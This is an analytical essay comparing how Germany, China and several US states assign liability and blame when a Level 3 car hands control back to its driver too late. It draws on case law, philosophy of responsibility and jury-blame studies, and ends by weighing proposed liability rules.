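Germany has allowed Level 3 driving since June 2017. Before that, it was unlawful or at least of doubtful legality, according to *Autonomes und automatisiertes Fahren auf der Straße* (2018), a briefing by the German parliament's research service. The traffic rules assumed that a human controlled the car throughout.

Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, a legal publisher's copy of the Road Traffic Act, sets out the present rules. Section 1a requires the system to alert the driver with a "sufficient time reserve" before it gives up control. Section 1b allows drivers to turn away from the traffic and the controls, but they must remain alert enough to take over without delay if the system asks them to, or if they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer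 hold.

The second duty, which concerns the conditions of use, has no counterpart in the British immunity. If the system may operate only in dry weather and snow begins to cover the windscreen, a German driver must take over even if the car gives no warning. This does not create a general duty to look for obstacles. The system is supposed to handle hazards such as a van standing in the lane. A driver reading email would probably not breach section 1b by failing to notice the van, although a court might decide otherwise if the driver looked up and saw that the car was not slowing.

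The permission to turn away from the road does not extend to Level 2. A government evaluation published by the Deutscher Bundestag states that doing so while using only driver-assistance systems can still count as negligence.

The mechanic has a straightforward claim against the car's keeper, usually its owner, who is strictly liable under section 7 for injuries caused by the car's operation. The keeper can avoid liability by proving force majeure, which teaching notes from the University of Augsburg describe as an extremely rare, unforeseeable event from outside road traffic. A software failure would not qualify. Compulsory insurance covers the claim.

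The law firm CMS's guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* puts the limits on strict liability for these systems at €10 million for personal injury and €2 million for property damage. Parliament set these at twice the ordinary limits in 2017. If one crash caused €12 million in personal injury damages, the victims would have to prove negligence or a product defect to recover the last €2 million.

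Section 18 also makes the driver liable, unless they can show they were not at fault. The driver in the example would argue that section 1b allowed them to read while the car drove itself, and that a duty to take over "without delay" cannot require anyone to do it in less time than the task takes. In German civil law, "without delay" means without culpable delay, so five seconds is not automatically too long. The driver would still have to persuade the court that the delay came from ordinary human limits and not, for example, from finishing a sentence before looking up.

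The presumption of fault does not apply in a criminal trial. German law has no immunity like Britain's, so a prosecutor could charge the driver with causing injury by negligence. The prosecutor would have to prove that the driver was careless and that a prompt response would have prevented the injury. If even a quick driver could not have avoided the van, the charge should fail. CMS notes that manufacturers' criminal liability for defective products is well established in Germany, but that how it applies to automated driving remains unclear.

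An injured driver is worse off in Germany than under the British scheme. Strict liability under section 7 does not protect people who were operating the vehicle, and section 1a treats whoever activates the system as its driver. A driver injured while reading email would therefore have to prove a defect or someone else's negligence, or rely on separate accident insurance.

Gen Re's *Revision of the Road Traffic Act* reports that the Bundestag rejected the upper house's recommendation to extend strict liability to manufacturers. The insurer that pays the mechanic can still seek compensation from the manufacturer for a defect. If the car gives four seconds' warning and many careful drivers need five to take over, that would support the argument that the time reserve was not sufficient. The manufacturer would also find it hard to deny that it had to provide enough time, since section 1a obliges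 it to declare in the system description that the car meets this requirement.

The German parliament left the length of the time reserve open, although the consumer federation vzbv had objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the draft did not define when a takeover request was timely. There is a case for leaving it open, because 10 seconds may be more than enough in a traffic jam and too little at 130 km/h. But a driver then learns whether the time was sufficient only when a judge decides after a crash.

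Regulation 157 fills part of the gap. A Level 3 system can qualify under section 1a by complying with international rules that apply in Germany, including Regulation 157's 10-second wait and its duty to brake in an emergency. Section 1a itself does not mention a minimal risk manoeuvre.

### China: new rules for a market that is still almost all Level 2

In August 2026, China's legislature gave a first reading to a revised Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on automated cars. *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, a panel discussion among lawyers in Legal Daily (November 2026), describes the draft as the first attempt to settle the status of these cars in national law, including who is responsible for violations. *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) reports that Beijing appears inclined to make the carmaker liable when a Level 3 system is active.

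If the law passes in that form, liability in the example will depend on what "active" means. The car was still driving itself when it hit the van, so the maker would probably be responsible. If the driver had seized the wheel half a second earlier, the system might have been off at impact, and the maker would argue that responsibility had already passed to the driver. Lawmakers could prevent that argument by basing liability on what caused the crash, as British law does for criminal offences, rather than on whether the system was on at impact.

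Until then, courts apply general traffic and product law. The Supreme People's Court explained how in an opinion on AI disputes issued in 2026, which the lawyer Tian Yongwei summarised for Legal Daily:

- Ordinary traffic law governs compensation after a crash, whether the car drives itself or assists a driver.
- If a defect in the car caused the crash, the victim may claim from the maker or the seller without proving carelessness.
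- If a defect in a driver-assistance car combined with the driver's fault, the victim may claim from both, and each pays according to its contribution.
- Makers and sellers are liable to consumers whom they misled about what the car could do.

The mechanic would first receive money from the car's compulsory insurance and then from any commercial policy. For any loss the insurance does not cover, the vehicle's side normally compensates a pedestrian who was not at fault, but it owes no more than 10% if it was not at fault itself. These two rules lead to very different sums if neither the driver nor the mechanic was at fault, which may be the case in the example. A product claim against the maker avoids this problem if the mechanic can prove a defect.

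The rule on combined causes also fits the example poorly. In Tian's summary, the rule applies to cars with driver assistance, and he illustrates it with a driver who falls asleep at Level 2 while the car fails to sound an alarm. At Level 3, the driver's inattention may not be a fault. A court could still divide liability under the Civil Code, but it would first have to decide what duty a driver who was reading email owes to other road users in the four seconds after the car asks for help.

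Chinese criminal law is settled only for Level 2. In a case the Supreme People's Court published to guide other courts, a drunk man surnamed Wang switched on the assistance system, defeated its monitoring with an add-on device and slept in the passenger seat while the car drove. The court held that he was still the driver, sentenced him to a month and a half of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan. Because the court reasoned that a Level 2 system only assists the driver, the ruling does not automatically apply to a car that the government has approved to drive itself.

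Qi Ming, a legal specialist at the carmaker Geely, told Legal Daily that late takeover requests had already caused crashes in China. He gave no details, but the admission is notable because he works for a manufacturer.

A mandatory Chinese national safety standard is due in July 2027. It will set technical requirements, not rules on who pays, but it may strengthen claims against makers because China's product law treats a breach of such a standard as a defect. Tian Zhipeng, a former Beijing prosecutor, told Legal Daily that a maker might in theory also commit a crime if its driving system broke a mandatory safety standard and caused serious harm.

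### The United States: three states, three operators

Congress has left liability for crashes mainly to the states, and their statutes do not agree on who operates a car that drives itself.

Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat, even while the technology is engaged. The car must be able to alert that person to a failure. It must then either require the person to take control or be able to stop if the person does not. The statute sets no minimum warning time.

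In Florida, by contrast, section 316.85 of the state's statutes treats an engaged automated driving system as the operator for the purposes of the traffic chapter, whether or not a person is in the car. Under Utah's 2019 law, a Level 3 system that asks a person to intervene remains responsible for complying with traffic law until it disengages.

In Utah, the driver in the example should not receive a ticket for how the car drove in the last four seconds, because the system never disengaged. The Florida driver has a similar defence. A California driver counts as the operator, but this does not prove carelessness, and the driver could still argue that the state had approved a system designed to let people look away.

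Serious charges are less predictable. Florida's vehicular homicide offence is outside the traffic chapter, so the rule that the system is the operator does not automatically apply. If the mechanic died, a prosecutor could argue that the person in the seat was still driving under the homicide statute. That person would reply that reading with the system engaged was lawful and therefore not reckless. No reported trial appears to have settled this for a Level 3 car.

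These statutes also create a practical problem, because a system cannot pay a fine or go to prison, and calling it the operator does not by itself identify the company legally responsible for it. Britain avoids this by requiring a named company for every authorised car.

In all three states, the mechanic's claim for compensation depends on ordinary negligence and product law. The driver would argue that five seconds was a reasonable response. The maker would have a harder case to defend, because the warning was shorter than most researchers recommend and the car did not brake in the four seconds it had. But the mechanic would need engineers to examine the software and explain the failure to a jury, which is slow and expensive.

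If the jury found the driver careful and was not persuaded of a defect, the mechanic could recover nothing from the driver or the manufacturer. This is the sharpest difference from Britain and Germany, where the insurer pays the victim first and then bears the cost of arguing with the manufacturer. An American victim has to win that argument before receiving any damages.

### What makers have promised, and what they still sell

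Carmakers have sometimes offered to accept more liability than the law requires. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Volvo was not selling such a car at the time. The magazine Road & Track reported in 2022 that Mercedes-Benz would take legal responsibility while Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, was engaged. The driver still had to stay available and respond to a request to take over.

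These promises are weakest around a handover. Under Regulation 157, the system remains engaged after a takeover request until the driver takes over or the car has stopped, so a maker that keeps its word should accept responsibility for the crash in the example. But if the driver grabs the wheel just before impact, the system is no longer engaged and the promise, read literally, no longer applies, which would leave that driver in a weaker position than one who keeps reading. The mechanic also cannot enforce a press statement as a contract, although a court may treat it as evidence of what the maker led buyers to expect, as Judge Bloom did with Tesla's public claims in Florida.

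BYD, a Chinese carmaker, made a more concrete offer in July 2025, when it promised to cover losses caused by its automated parking in China. Parking is an easier risk to accept because a car moving at walking pace can stop without needing a person to take over quickly.

Few drivers have been able to test the promises about Level 3. Honda leased about a hundred Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot in Germany from 2022 and later in California and Nevada, and BMW followed in Germany in 2024 with a system for the 7 Series. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class presented in January 2026, reportedly because of high costs and weak demand. Press reports early that year indicated that BMW would also drop its system when it updated the 7 Series.

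German law still allows Level 3 cars to be approved, according to a 2026 paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Yet buyers in Europe or the United States in late 2026 appear to have little or no choice of new ones.

China is slowly moving in the other direction. Its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models on 15 December 2025 for trials in designated parts of Beijing and Chongqing. Qi Ming said in November 2026 that all systems offered to ordinary consumers were still Level 2 or below, regardless of how they were advertised. Level 2 systems were in 70.5% of new cars, according to figures the ministry gave in July. Nearly all drivers of these cars still breach their duty if they look away, and the rules that would excuse them apply to cars that consumers cannot yet buy.

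## Is it fair to blame someone who could not have acted in time?

It is unfair to blame people for failing to act when they had less time than any human needs. They may still deserve blame for something they did earlier, such as looking away from the road or using the system where it was not meant to be used. How much blame they deserve depends on whether they had a duty to watch and whether the system's design made it realistic to expect them to.

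Blame here means the judgement that someone did wrong and deserves censure. The law can make people pay without blaming them, as Germany does with the keeper of a car, but a criminal conviction normally expresses blame.

### The argument from control

The case for the driver has three steps:

1. A person deserves blame for failing to prevent a harm only if that person had a fair chance to prevent it.
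2. A driver who receives control with less time left than any human needs to take over has no such chance.
3. That driver therefore does not deserve blame for failing to prevent the harm after the handover.

The first step rests on the common view that responsibility requires control. Matthias says in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are in control only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have suitable alternatives. He imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, he thinks nobody would hold the technician responsible. A driver who gets control of a car half a second before a collision is in much the same position, although the delay comes from the driver's reaction time rather than the distance to Mars.

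Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, consider it a form of defamation to publicly blame someone for a death they never had a real chance to prevent. They think it is worse when the state does it, because a conviction is a public statement about a person and ought to be true. On this view, convicting a driver for what he failed to do in the last half-second before a crash would be wrong even if the sentence were light.

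The second step is very secure when time is extremely short, since even the fastest group in the takeover experiments needed 0.69 seconds on average. With four seconds, many drivers, but not all, could do something useful. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would excuse a driver if the average driver had no real chance either. That test works for the extreme cases, but it does not settle whether to blame a careful driver who is slower than average.

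The conclusion is also narrow, because it covers only what the driver failed to do after the handover.

### Fault before the handover

Someone can accept that a driver had no time to prevent a crash and still blame the driver for an earlier choice. A drunk driver cannot excuse a crash by saying that his reactions were too slow, because he chose to drive drunk. Similarly, a driver who looked at a phone for eight seconds before the automated system disengaged could have watched the road instead.

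Someone who could not have acted in time can fairly be blamed for earlier conduct only if that conduct was wrong, the person could have foreseen the danger and behaved differently, and the conduct contributed to the harm. George McGee, the driver in the Florida case, meets all three conditions, so the late disengagement does little to excuse him. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Arizona prosecuted after the Tempe crash, also had a duty to watch the road and was employed to do so.

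The reply also applies to the decision to use a system in the wrong place, such as on a wet road, because the driver makes that choice without time pressure. But if the car accepts the command, an ordinary driver may reasonably take that as a sign that the road is suitable.

Blaming a supervisor for not intervening assumes that people can keep watching, which is hard when accidents are rare. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite German figures for 2005 to 2009, when cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would need 97 years to cover that distance. If an automated car were safer still, its supervisor could expect to watch for more than a lifetime before needing to intervene. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept a duty to intervene as long as it reduces accidents, but call it morally indefensible once people typically cannot fulfil it.

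A duty to watch is easier to defend for Level 2 systems than for fully automated cars, because Level 2 systems make mistakes far more often, which gives their drivers more reason to stay alert. The duty becomes harder to defend as a system improves, until the system is good enough that nobody needs to watch it.

The driver's blame also depends on how their attention failed. A driver chooses to open a news article, but has less control over a mind that wanders after an uneventful hour. Even then, the driver could have noticed the boredom and switched the automation off or taken a break. A manufacturer that knew attention would fade and did little about it is also to blame, but that does not automatically reduce the driver's blame. A jury's percentages of fault must add up to 100, but moral blame has no fixed total, so both can be seriously at fault.

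Crash reports from China could mean that automation erodes drivers' attention or that drivers abuse the automation. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* (2026) covers news reports from 2015 to 2025. Distraction was a factor in 28.7% of the reported crashes involving cars with low-level automation and in 9.8% of those involving other vehicles. Speeding was also more common in the crashes involving automated cars, at 24.0% against 13.1%, which fading attention does not explain as well. Journalists may also be more likely to mention a phone when the car was partly driving itself.

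The argument that a driver is to blame for earlier carelessness is much weaker at Level 3, because someone reading email before the takeover request has done nothing wrong. It still applies to a driver who fell asleep, ignored an obvious mechanical failure, or finished reading a paragraph before responding to the request.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin conclude that all users of automated cars should share the cost of crashes, through a tax or compulsory insurance, and that nobody should single out the user whose car crashes for blame. They take seriously the objection that this user was already at fault before the crash for using the car, since everyone knows that automation can fail, because every car journey puts other people at risk. But this user took the same risk as every other user and was simply unlucky.

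Philosophers also disagree about whether luck affects how much blame an earlier fault can carry. Many drivers glance at a phone for five seconds and hit nothing. Thomas Nagel held that a careless driver who kills a child has much more to answer for than an equally careless driver who meets no child. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin disagree. They argue that no driver is ever perfectly careful, and that it would be absurd if the slightest lapse suddenly made luck matter enormously. If they are right, a driver who looked away for five seconds deserves blame only for looking away, whether or not there was a fire engine ahead. Criminal law is generally closer to Nagel's view, since it punishes causing a death much more severely than careless driving that harms nobody.

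### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person can similarly protect a machine. When a complex system fails, the nearest operator may take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control, while the system keeps its good reputation. Even if nobody plans this, Elish thinks it can result from how a system is built and how journalists cover an accident.

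One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a misleading reading. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the design of the control room, but also wrote that without human failures this would have been a minor incident. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging problem that started the accident.

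Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, when he should have pushed it down. The aircraft's systems then made matters worse. The nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this model but had not reached this aircraft. American headlines focused on the pilots.

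Elish accepts the obvious objection that these operators made serious mistakes. She writes that the plant operators' actions "led to the accident and exacerbated its severity", and that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. Her complaint is that the operators received far more of the blame than their share of control justified. This idea is harder to refute than it should be, because without an independent way to measure the right share of blame, people can apply the label to any operator they feel sorry for.

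Elish names an exception, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine in which a software error led to massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents. Elish infers that operators are most exposed to blame just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the machine.

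In both of her main cases, the operators had time to act but needed better information and more practice. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and the aircraft took four minutes and twenty seconds to fall. A driver who gets control half a second before impact has a stronger excuse than those operators, because even perfect understanding would not help. But in most of the Autopilot crashes, the hazard was visible for several seconds, so the driver was more like the pilots, who had enough time to act but were poorly prepared to use it.

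Her account of how regulators certify autopilots also applies closely to cars. An aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. A carmaker that gave its driver a fixed ten seconds could make the same argument, even if some careful drivers needed twelve.

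### If the driver is not to blame, is anyone?

Matthias used the Mars example to introduce a broader problem he calls the responsibility gap. Traditionally, he argues, the operator is responsible when a machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. For example, the owner of a candle is at fault if it burns down a house in the ordinary way, but the maker is at fault if it explodes. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither rule, because the operator does not control it and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do.

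A late handover seems to produce such a gap, because the driver had no time and the engineers may say that nobody could have foreseen how the software would interpret the scene. That defence is often weak. Even if the makers of a learning system cannot predict exactly how it will behave, they know that it will sometimes be wrong, and they choose how much time a person gets when it is. In the Tempe crash, people at Uber chose the one-second delay before braking, even if nobody could have predicted how the software would classify Elaine Herzberg.

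The responsibility gap matters more for blame than for compensation, since Matthias notes that society often spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later divided the problem into four gaps, one of which, the culpability gap, is specifically about blame.

Other philosophers have tried to prevent the gap from arising. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took the term "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that humans should keep such control over lethal force but nobody had worked out what it meant. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on may have neither the information nor the options to control anything.

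They set two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use who properly understands it.

A car that steers towards a parked fire engine fails the tracking condition, because everyone involved has an overwhelming reason not to hit it and the car does not respond to that reason. Switching the automation off half a second before impact does not fix this, because the driver cannot act on that reason in time. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues more generally that adding a human supervisor guarantees little when the system acts much faster than people can.

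Under the tracing condition, responsibility then depends on what the people who chose the timing of the handover understood. If an engineer understood that drivers would sometimes get half a second, responsibility can be traced to that engineer or to the managers who approved the design. If nobody understood this, the car was not under meaningful human control and, according to the theory, should not have been on the road in that form. The theory gives more guidance on how to design a car than on how to divide blame after a crash. It also doesn't specify whose reasons the car should follow when they conflict, for example when the driver is in a hurry and a pedestrian wants to cross.

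Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also note that some kinds of civil liability require only that a person helped to cause the harm. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so punishing people who lacked these would be unfair, and prosecutors might struggle to convict them.

Engineers can partly test whether drivers feel in control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* describes a simulator experiment on silent failures in which 24 volunteers were less likely to feel that the car understood them when they had to steer against it. The volunteers were young, the drives lasted less than two minutes, and the researchers had told them to expect errors, so the study shows little about how people supervise a car that has worked well for a year.

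### Whom do people blame?

Jurors decide many of these cases, even if philosophers may excuse a driver who had no time to act. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies on how Americans assign blame when a human and a machine share control of a car. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. Either the human or the machine was driving, and the other was supposed to step in after a mistake. Participants then rated each one's blame from 0 to 100.

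In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever had swerved, human or machine. In the other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, so both were at fault. The table shows how much higher participants rated the human than the machine in these cases.

| Study | Participants analysed | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
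|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Stories in which the car had to hit either one person or five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation news articles | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Imitation news articles | 2.6 points |

The first three studies combined ratings of blame with ratings of how much each driver caused the death. The figure for Study 1 includes cars with two human or two machine drivers.

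Much of the difference came from leniency towards the machine. Participants gave the machines 68 points when one drove and another failed to correct it, but gave the machine only 57 when it drove in the same way and a human failed to correct it. They did not consistently place more blame on whoever could act last, so drivers who receive control at the end may not be blamed more for that reason alone.

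Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too easy on carmakers when both human and machine have erred, leaving carmakers with too little reason to improve their designs. They suggest that national safety rules may be needed to push carmakers to do so. The direction of the effect is convincing, since people blamed the human more in all five studies, but its size is not. The difference was only 2.6 points in the largest and most representative study. If jurors turned those ratings into shares of fault, the human would get about 51%. The Florida jury gave McGee 67%, which his phone and his record of misuse explain better than a general bias does.

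The human in these stories also had a chance to swerve, so the stories do not show whether people excuse someone who had none. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing this. In that study, 250 people read that a partly automated car had suddenly told its driver to take over and that the driver had failed to prevent a crash. Depending on the version, the driver had been watching the road, choosing a podcast, reading the news, or daydreaming.

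Participants understood that distraction made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but they did not hold the driver any less responsible or shift blame to the car or its maker. They blamed drivers who had daydreamed no less than those who had chosen to read. Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because automation itself makes attention drift.

The participants could defend their judgments with the earlier-fault argument. Many wrote that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and had not done so. That is a reasonable defense for blaming the driver who was reading the news, but it does not explain why they judged the daydreamer just as harshly. The experiment varied the driver's attention but not the time available, so it does not show how people would judge an attentive driver with half a second to act. Another limitation is that most participants had rarely or never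 driven a partly automated car.

Other studies have produced different results, mostly because they asked different questions:

- Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) describes experiments by Peng Liu and colleagues in which only one side caused the crash. Participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than they blamed a human driver for a comparable crash, and wanted the victim to receive more money.
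- Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, used a crash like the one in Tempe. People blamed a professional test driver more than the manufacturer, but they blamed an ordinary driver and the manufacturer equally.
- Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, surveyed 1,657 people in China and South Korea. The more automated the car was, the less responsible they held the human, partly because they thought the human had less control. At Level 3 they wanted the driver and the manufacturer to share responsibility.
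- Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who’s to Blame*, tested 628 people on cases in which a human and a machine acted independently. Blame depended on who had broken a rule, whether human or machine, and blaming one more meant blaming the other less.

Together these results suggest that jurors will care most about whether the driver made a mistake. They may be harsher on the machine's maker than they would be on a careless human if they think the machine alone failed, but the maker's share of the blame shrinks if they think the driver failed too. A lawyer for a Level 2 driver cannot rely on proving that the driver had too little time to react in the last second, because jurors may accept that and still blame the driver for not paying attention in the minutes before. The lawyer also has to explain why attention fades under automation. Beckers and colleagues did not show their participants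 the research on this, so it is unknown whether it would have changed their minds.

Jurors should be more receptive to a Level 3 driver who was lawfully reading, though perhaps not entirely. In *Not in Control, but Liable*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) found that people may blame even the users of fully driverless cars because they expect the users to foresee what might happen, rather than because they think the users are in control.

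These participants all read about invented or simplified crashes, alone and with nothing at stake. Real jurors hear witnesses, follow a judge's instructions and have to persuade one another. Awad and colleagues think careful instructions and expert testimony can reduce such biases, but doubt that these measures remove them.

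## Which rule should govern the seconds around a handover?

Two rules together would deal best with late handovers. An insurer should pay the injured person promptly, and the company behind the automation should then bear the cost unless the driver had a fixed period of at least 10 seconds to take over. A harder case remains, in which the car issues no takeover request because it failed to detect the hazard.

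### Five rules and the case for each

The oldest rule keeps the driver responsible for the whole journey. Minond, in a paper on American law, writes that this rule applied to every driver-assistance system on the US market in spring 2022, whether or not the system was active when the car crashed. The rule is clear, and many drivers do have time to act. Skadden's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019), an article by defence lawyers, cites a driver who had stopped paying attention to the road and missed a seven-second window to avoid a collision. In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman warn that an American court may also apply this rule at Level 3 and hold the driver criminally responsible while the car drives itself, because the manufacturer's description of its product does not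 bind the court.

Under a second proposal, a company is the legal driver until a person deliberately takes over. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, helped to draft it as reporter for the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), a model law for American states. The reasoning, as Smith puts it in *Automation*, a set of lecture slides, is that "when everyone is responsible, no one is responsible." An owner could register an automated car only if a company had declared itself the car's "automated-driving provider". That company would be the exclusive driver whenever the automation was driving, and would remain so, even if the system stopped working, until a human ended the automated operation by a command or another deliberate act.

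The model law defines who the driver is under a state's vehicle code and leaves other legal remedies unchanged, so applying it to compensation means extending its logic. It also excludes driver assistance, and therefore every Level 2 car. *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, from the free-market think tank CEI, supports most of the law but objects that the conditions for becoming a provider needlessly restrict who may own and manage fleets. Feedback collected by the Washington State Transportation Commission on a bill based on the same idea described the framework as good but lacking details important for safety.

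In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) would keep the manufacturer responsible for a fixed period after a takeover request. They start from a legal fiction, a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same care as an attentive, unimpaired human. The manufacturer is liable if the computer driver is negligent. They divide driving into four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. Supervisory mode covers any car that steers itself but still relies on a person, so the same rules apply to Level 2 and Level 3.

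In this mode, the computer driver has the duty of care while it steers. The duty returns to the human 10 seconds after the car requests a takeover or the human ignores a warning to pay attention, as Koopman explains in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*. The draft statute in Widen and Koopman's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024) specifies a part of the transition in which the human cannot be at fault as a matter of law, so a jury would not have to decide whether, for example, four seconds was too slow. The protection is limited, because a person must still intervene when it is reasonable to expect them to know that they should, according to Koopman's *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023).

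Others would leave the matter to juries, which already divide fault case by case, as one did between Tesla and George McGee in Florida. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* opposes bills that would assign liability for automated cars by statute, calling such rules premature and unnecessary for safety. A jury can also weigh facts that legislators would not anticipate, such as McGee's long record of misuse. Widen and Koopman reply that courts would take years to settle the question and might settle it differently from state to state.

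Finally, an insurer or a fund could pay first and argue about fault later, as British law provides for cars on the government's list. *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018) explains that these claims were kept within ordinary motor insurance to get money to victims faster. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that the insurer may refuse or limit payment if the crash resulted from an unauthorised modification or a missed software update. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would go further, replacing most fault and defect claims with a system of manufacturer responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* takes as its model the settlement between American labour and management a century ago, in which workers gave up most rights to sue their employers in return for guaranteed compensation for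 injuries. Abraham and Rabin's abstract, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Manufacturers' liability for crashes in automated vehicles*, stresses that automated and conventional cars will share the road for decades.

### The same crash at 1, 6 and 15 seconds

The Level 3 car from the earlier example is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a broken-down van while its driver lawfully reads email. The car issues a takeover request but does not slow down. The driver never touches the controls, and the car injures a mechanic beside the van. The table shows who would be liable for the injury if the crash came 1, 6 or 15 seconds after the request, and if the car had issued no request. The grace period is 10 seconds, and the jury's decisions are predictions.

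| Rule | 1 s | 6 s | 15 s | No request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver answers throughout | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Company is the legal driver | Company | Company | Company, though the driver may be liable for ignoring the request | Company |
| Company answers for a 10-second grace period | Company | Company | Driver, and the company too if a defect contributed | Company |
| Jury divides fault | Probably the company alone | Probably both | Probably both, with the larger share for the driver | Probably the company alone |
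| Insurer pays first | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

Nobody could have stopped the car in one second, even by reacting instantly. Only the rule that holds drivers liable throughout would make the driver, who was reading email, bear the loss.

The rules diverge most at six seconds. A driver could stop in time by braking within 3.9 seconds of the request. Most people manage that in an urgent takeover, but on the log-normal pattern used earlier, about one driver in five would be too slow. A jury would have to decide whether a driver who braked too late was careless or had a slow but normal reaction time. The grace period avoids that question and saves a trial, but it also excuses a driver who heard the alert and finished an email before responding.

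By 15 seconds, almost anyone could have braked in time. The company nevertheless remains the legal driver under the Uniform Law Commission's text, because ignoring a request is not the same as deliberately taking over. That looks too generous to the human driver, although the text does not rule out a separate negligence claim. The company also bears some blame, because a car approved under UN Regulation No. 157 would normally have begun a minimal risk manoeuvre at about 10 seconds.

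The insurer's row never changes because insurer-first payment determines only who pays the mechanic. The insurer's later claim against the company still depends on one of the other rules, so lawmakers can combine insurer-first payment with any of them.

The results could change if the driver grabbed the wheel just before impact. A rule that made the driver responsible at once would punish them for trying to prevent the crash. The Uniform Law Commission leaves such cases to the courts but suggests that, if a human reasonably takes over to escape an imminent danger the system caused, a court may treat the automated operation as continuing until the danger has passed, caused harm or grown worse. A rule with a grace period needs to include the same protection.

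### When the car never asks

A rule that counts time from the takeover request doesn't work if the car never makes one, so the law needs a default for that case. Holding the company responsible gives it a reason to improve its sensors, whereas holding the human responsible benefits companies with poor sensors, because a car that can't detect a van will never request a takeover to avoid it.

At Level 3 the second default is easy to defend, because the manufacturer has told the driver not to watch. The trial lawyers' association made this argument to Congress in *Testimony of Daniel Hinkle for the American Association for Justice* (2020). Hinkle argued that an automated car differs from a conventional one because the manufacturer promises that the system can drive without supervision from anyone inside, not because of the software alone. He accepted that a human was still legally driving a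 car with Level 2 software even after falling asleep.

Koopman instead draws the line at steering. He argues in the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Part 2 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen* that once a car steers continuously, the car is driving and the person is supervising, whatever the manufacturer calls it. This disagreement matters more than the choice between 5 and 10 seconds, because nearly all the cars in the crash records are Level 2. In the Culver City crash, the Tesla was still steering when it hit the fire engine and had never issued a takeover request. The model law would treat the human as the driver. Under Widen and Koopman's rules, the computer driver had the duty of care and plainly breached it, but the human might share the fault for failing to intervene when the danger was obvious.

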